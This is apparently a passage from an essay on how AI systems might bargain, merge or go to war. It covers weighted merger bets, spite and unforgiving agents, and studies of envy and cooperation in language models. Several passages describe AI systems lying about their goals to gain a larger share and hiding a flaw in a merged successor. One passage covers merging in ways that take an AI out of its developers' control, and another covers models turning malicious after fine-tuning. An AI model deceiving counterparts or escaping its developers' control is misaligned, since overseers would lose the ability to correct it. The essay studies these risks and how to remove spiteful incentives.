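Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 27, while an even split would give each 20. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, it always splits the cake. Outside that range, it gives one of them the whole cake whatever its colour.

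The shifts add up quickly. If A assigns probability 0.6 to each of ten observations the successor makes, and B assigns 0.4, A's weight grows to about 58 times B's. B agreed to this because it expected to be the better predictor.

Such bets make sense only if A and B still disagree after discussion. Critch assumes that they know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. If A knows that B has seen evidence that A hasn't, A would do better to ask for the evidence than to bet, and Critch suggests that A might give up some of its weight in exchange. The bets can also turn out badly if the successor knows more than either of them, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out about a similar arrangement. If the robot knew that red and green were equally likely, it could see that the bet was worth only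 15 to each person and that both would be better off splitting the cake.

### What could go wrong

A system can gain by lying about its goal. Suppose A and B both have square-root goals and agree on equal weights, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1. If both are honest, the successor splits the unit evenly. If A claims that its goal is proportional, the successor maximises x + √(1 − x) and gives A three quarters. The successor will then also take gambles on A's behalf that A would have refused, but A may accept this in exchange for the larger share.

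Under Nash's rule, a side can gain by exaggerating its strength. If A convinces B that a war is worth 0.5 to A instead of 0.4, A's chance of winning the draw rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If both claim a war is worth 0.55 to them, no deal can satisfy both claims, although the true bargaining range is still 0.2 wide. Critch mentions the temptation to exaggerate among the problems a workable negotiation system would have to solve.

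Peitler's partial remedy is a procedure for an arbitrator who doesn't know what the parties want. Each proposal includes a claim about how much it is worth to each party, as a fraction of the value of that party's favourite outcome. If the parties disagree about the proposal, each can accept it or gamble on getting its favourite outcome, with a probability equal to the claimed fraction. If A claims a settlement is worth 0.6 to B when it is worth only 0.5, B does better by gambling, so the proposal fails. However, the procedure assumes the parties already know each other's utilities and, for a single indivisible item, requires that they allow draws.

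A and B may be unable to say exactly what their own utility functions are. *why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a question posted online in 2023, expresses doubt that AI systems will have explicit utility functions to merge. It compares reading another AI's code to humans looking at each other's brain scans. In Wang, Li and Chen's tests, none of the fitted utility functions predicted the small reasoning model's choices well, which lends this doubt some support.

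Building a system with an agreed utility function is also difficult, as the mixed results of Dhoot and colleagues' training for caution suggest. If A and B wanted different things, a small error in the successor's weights might do little harm, because a wide range of weights would give the same result. With two proportional goals and a shared stake, changing w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches which side gets everything. This is another reason to prefer an explicit rule for the disputed part, such as giving A the machine if a hidden number is below 70. Such a rule doesn't depend on measuring anyone's utility, although A and B still have to make sure the successor will follow it.

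A's developers might not allow a merger. Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't. He worries that this would put the controllable AI at a disadvantage against systems that could merge freely. But its developers would have good reason to accept the disadvantage, because a merger would make them lose control of the AI and its resources.

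The handover gives each side an opportunity to attack. Suppose each system's chance of winning a war equals its share of the weapons the two still hold, and the successor can't yet protect anyone. If A hands over 40 per cent of its weapons before B hands over any, B holds 62.5 per cent of what is left. A war is then worth 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5 to B, the same as a fair merger. If A handed over any more, B would do better to attack.

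They could reduce this danger by taking turns. If each hands over a tenth of its original weapons at a time and A goes first, B has no reason to attack until each has a fifth left and A hands over half of what it still has. By then the successor holds 85 per cent of all the weapons and could protect A. The successor would have to be trustworthy before then, because if B had hidden a flaw in it, A might not find out until A had too few weapons left to fight either B or the successor.

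## Disputes that none of these methods can settle

A split, a payment, a draw and a merged agent all work by sharing out what a war would have destroyed, which is 0.2 of the unit in the running example. If war would destroy nothing that A or B values, no settlement can offer them more than war does. Clifton points out that such a war could still do great harm by human standards.

### When the winner still has enough

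Suppose again that A and B each need at least 0.6 of the unit to get any value from it. No split can satisfy both, but the 0.8 left after a war is enough for the winner. Each system has a 0.5 chance of winning, so it values war at 0.5, the same as a fair draw for the unit. War is no worse than the draw because the winner has no use for the fifth of the unit that the fighting destroys.

The table shows each system's chance of success for three thresholds. In the last column, there is a 10 per cent chance that war ruins both sides.

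| Share each system needs | Even split | Fair draw | War | War that may ruin both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If each system needs 0.9, the draw is clearly better. The difficult cases are those in which no split meets both thresholds and neither threshold exceeds 1 − d, the amount the winner keeps. When d is 0.001, these include any two systems that each need more than half of the unit but no more than 99.9 per cent of it.

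Even then, A and B have no positive reason to fight, because war and the draw are worth the same to each. Any risk r of mutual ruin makes the draw better, since war is then worth only 0.5(1 − r) to each, while the draw is still worth 0.5. If r is 0.1, both would accept any draw that gives A between a 45 and a 55 per cent chance. A 10 per cent chance that fighting destroys more than 0.4 of the unit has the same effect, because the winner would then hold less than it needs. Two systems could hardly be certain that a war between them carried neither risk, so they should rarely be exactly indifferent.

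But the loser of the draw is unusually hard to restrain. A consolation share of 0.4 is worthless to a system that needs 0.6. No penalty can deter it either, because it has already failed at its only goal. A and B would have to bind themselves to the result before the draw, or merge into a single agent whose goal includes the draw.

In a footnote, Clifton claims that war between rational agents over an indivisible issue isn't inefficient for them. This is true of two systems that each need 0.6 and see no risk of ruin, but not of A and B with proportional goals and an indivisible unit, since both would do better by drawing lots if they could trust each other to respect the result.

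### When each wants the other to have less

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. To see what spite does to bargaining, suppose that A and B each subtract k times what the rival holds from what they hold themselves. A share x is then worth x − k(1 − x) to A, or (1 + k)x − k. In a war, A either holds 1 − d itself or sees B hold it, so war is worth

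(1 − d)[p − k(1 − p)] = (1 − d)[(1 + k)p − k].

A prefers peace when (1 + k)x − k is at least this much. Adding k to both sides and dividing by 1 + k gives

x ≥ p(1 − d) + kd/(1 + k).

Without spite, A would accept p(1 − d), so kd/(1 + k) is the extra share that its spite makes it demand. B demands the same extra amount. The two together take 2kd/(1 + k) out of a bargaining range that was d wide, leaving

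d(1 − k)/(1 + k).

| k | Smallest share A accepts | Width of the range | Value of an even split or fair draw | Value of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.53 | None | −0.50 | −0.40 |

At k = 1, whatever one system gains, the other loses, and both are indifferent between an even split, a fair draw and war. When k is above 1, both prefer war to either settlement because war destroys resources that the rival might have held. The risk of mutual ruin gives two threshold systems a reason to draw lots, but it makes war more attractive to two systems this hostile.

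A merger wouldn't preserve the stake either. If k is 2 and the successor gives A's and B's goals equal weight, using any part of the unit for either goal lowers its score, so it destroys the whole unit. A and B would both agree to this, because each values an outcome where neither holds anything at 0 and war at −0.4. They would avoid war but destroy five times as much as it would have.

It takes two hostile parties to eliminate the range. If A's spite is k_A and B's is k_B, the width becomes

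d(1 − k_A k_B) / [(1 + k_A)(1 + k_B)],

which is positive as long as the two numbers multiply to less than 1. If A subtracts four times what B holds and B has no ill will towards A, the range is still 0.04 wide. B just has to give A nearly all of what they save by not fighting.

### Unforgiving agents and infinite stakes

Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish their counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but the settlement they prefer. If A insists on 0.55 of the unit and B insists on half, they fight, although both shares lie inside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. They behave like two systems that have locked in incompatible demands, except that neither chose its demand as a tactic. A backup procedure wouldn't help them, because each prefers punishment to compromise. Whether unforgiving agents fight depends on whether they prefer the same settlement, so two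 that both want an even split will never fight over it.

Losing might also be infinitely bad for an agent. Suppose A's only aim is that a certain computation never runs anywhere, and B exists to run it. If A values failure at minus infinity, every gamble with some chance of failure has an expected value of minus infinity, so A can't use expected value to tell a war it will probably win from one it will probably lose. A more workable version of A would compare the chances of failure first and consider resources only to break ties.

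This agent would still choose a draw over a war with the same odds, because the draw leaves more resources. But it would refuse a draw that gave it a 49.9 per cent chance if it expected a 50 per cent chance from war, however much the war would destroy. If B has the same kind of goal, the two agents can agree on a draw only if their estimates of their own chances of winning a war total no more than 1, instead of the 1.25 that proportional goals allow. After a draw, no finite penalty would stop the loser from attacking if it still had any chance of winning.

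Infinite stakes can also favour peace. If A can't bear to be eliminated, it has a strong reason to prefer an even split that leaves both systems secure to a war that carries a large risk of eliminating it. A would then accept a share much smaller than 0.4. Infinite stakes prevent agreement only when every available settlement may leave one side with the outcome it can't bear.

### How AI systems could acquire such goals

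Clifton calls the pure cases of spite and unforgivingness "prima facie quite unlikely" and is more concerned about milder versions, which narrow the bargaining range and so make other causes of war more dangerous. For instance, with k at 0.5, a split can suit both A and B only if each estimates its own chance of winning at about 54 per cent or less, instead of 62. There is still a bargaining range, but a small misjudgement is enough to cause a war.

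Clifton is particularly worried about training that rewards agents for doing better than their opponents. Suppose A can give up 0.01 of what it has to destroy 0.05 of what B has. A should refuse if developers select the agents with the highest scores, but it should accept if they select whichever of the two finishes ahead, because it gains 0.04 on B. An agent that learns to maximise its lead over a single rival has a k of exactly 1, the value at which the bargaining range disappears.

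Biologists have studied the same incentive in evolution. Spite, in W. D. Hamilton's sense, is a willingness to harm oneself to harm another more. Standard evolutionary models rule out spite because they compare a strategy's score with the whole population's average. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a 2003 model by John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz in which a strategy instead spreads according to its score minus its opponent's. Morgan and Steiglitz also allow for intermediate cases by subtracting only a fraction of the opponent's score. This fraction, between 0 and 1, works just like k.

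Larger groups may weaken spite. If an agent's score is its own result minus the average of ten rivals' results, its k towards each rival is only 0.1, and the range between two such agents would be about 0.16 wide. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) simulated the evolution of players who divide a sum of money and similarly found that, when selection was strong, spite was rarer in populations of 100 than in populations of 10 or 20.

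The Center on Long-Term Risk also suggests that spite can benefit an AI if others know about it. If A has a k of 1 and B has none, A's smallest acceptable share rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and a well-informed B will offer 0.5 rather than fight. Training could therefore favour spite in A because it gains A an extra 0.1. But if training favours the same trait in B, the bargaining range closes and neither gains. An AI could also learn vengefulness by imitating people, who often retaliate when it does them no good. The Center considers a general wish to do others serious harm rare in humans, but a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing very common.

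Training might even produce unforgiving agents that never punish anyone during training. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other cheats and then punishes it forever. If the threat works, neither agent cheats or punishes, so training never corrects the harshness of the punishment. The agents might later inflict that punishment on a rival that merely has a different idea of a fair share. Clifton also cites a 2003 bargaining model by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi in which a minority of unforgiving agents can persist if being more rational carries a disadvantage.

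Hostility can arise without competition. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* notes that models have sometimes turned malicious after fine-tuning on data as innocuous as unpopular aesthetic preferences. It suggests that a language model learns bundles of traits that occur together in its training text, so reinforcing one trait may bring in others, possibly including spite or sadism.

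### Evidence from current models

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models for envy. Each model chose among four options that gave points to itself and to another model. It could then change its choice after being told which model was ahead, and again after being shown the other's supposed choice. The researchers ran 896 of these conversations for each of three sets of payoffs.

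In one set of options, the highest-scoring option for the model gave it 5 points and its rival 7, and the next gave 4 and 2. The other two kept the model's two-point lead but gave both sides fewer points. GPT-5-mini chose 4 and 2, and wrote that the 5-point option would put it behind. This choice implies that 4 − 2k is greater than 5 − 7k, so k is above 0.2. The model also passed over the options that lowered both scores equally, so k is below 1. Two rivals with k between 0.2 and 1 would have a bargaining range less than 0.14 wide in the running example.

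Ramamoorthy and colleagues list GPT-5-mini's answer as an example of non-envious reasoning, although it gave up a point to stay ahead. They apply the word envy only to harsher choices. Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after the opponent made an aggressive move, and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes took a loss itself while badly hurting its opponent. The prompts described a competitive evaluation, and the account of the results relies largely on selected conversations, so the results are better evidence of how models play a contest than of a lasting wish to harm.

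A model that takes 4 and 2 may also dislike being behind, which would have a very different effect on A and B. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated two weights for Google's Gemma from games in which one side proposes a division and the other can reject it. Gemma subtracted about 0.45 for each unit it was behind and about 0.54 for each unit it was ahead, whereas humans usually mind being behind more than being ahead. For two systems with Gemma's weights, an even split is worth 0.5 and war is worth almost nothing, because they dislike both possible results. They would accept any division that gave A between 0.24 and 0.76. The paper also reports that Gemma accepted any positive offer, which on the usual formula implies a weight near zero for being behind, and that weight would make the range wider.

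The scoring rule can determine which behaviour developers select. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) entered 75 strategies in 20 tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. With ChatGPT-4o, the cooperative and neutral strategies scored as well as two players who always cooperate. The aggressive ones lowered both players' scores, but lowered the opponent's more. A developer who ranked by total score would discard the aggressive strategies, while one who counted head-to-head wins would keep them.

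Newer models differ widely in how much they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, over 51,906 trials. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and shifted unpredictably from one version of a model to the next. A purely selfish player would also refuse to cooperate in many of these games, so a low rate isn't evidence of spite. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round, when a selfish player has nothing to gain by cooperating.

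Some models seem to value their rivals' success. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes agents' choices with a formula that adds a multiple of the other players' payoffs, so a positive multiple is the opposite of spite. Over repeated rounds between identical agents, the multiple tended to drift towards 1. If A and B each valued the other's holdings at two thirds of their own or more, either would let the other have the whole indivisible unit rather than fight, so they wouldn't need a draw or a way to bind the loser.

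### Removing the incentive

Developers can hold contests without rewarding harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* recommends splitting contestants into two pools. Each contestant plays only against members of the other pool and is ranked only against members of its own, so it gains nothing by hurting an opponent. A neutral judge may also help. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), a study of language models debating under competitive pressure, a fair judge made competitive behaviour less frequent. Increasing the group from four agents to ten made no significant difference.

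The Center on Long-Term Risk also suggests giving agents some reward for benefiting others and filtering out examples of human spite. It isn't confident that this would work on an AI whose training has already failed to give it the intended goals. For the approach to work, developers would have to predict which motives a training environment produces, and those motives would have to persist as the system became more capable.

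Removing spite could also weaken a system's bargaining position. If A lost its k of 1, B might offer it 0.4 instead of 0.5. The Center expects this effect to be small, because rivals may be unable to see how spiteful a system is, or may have fixed their demands beforehand. In either case, B would have offered 0.4 even to a spiteful A, which would have refused it and fought.
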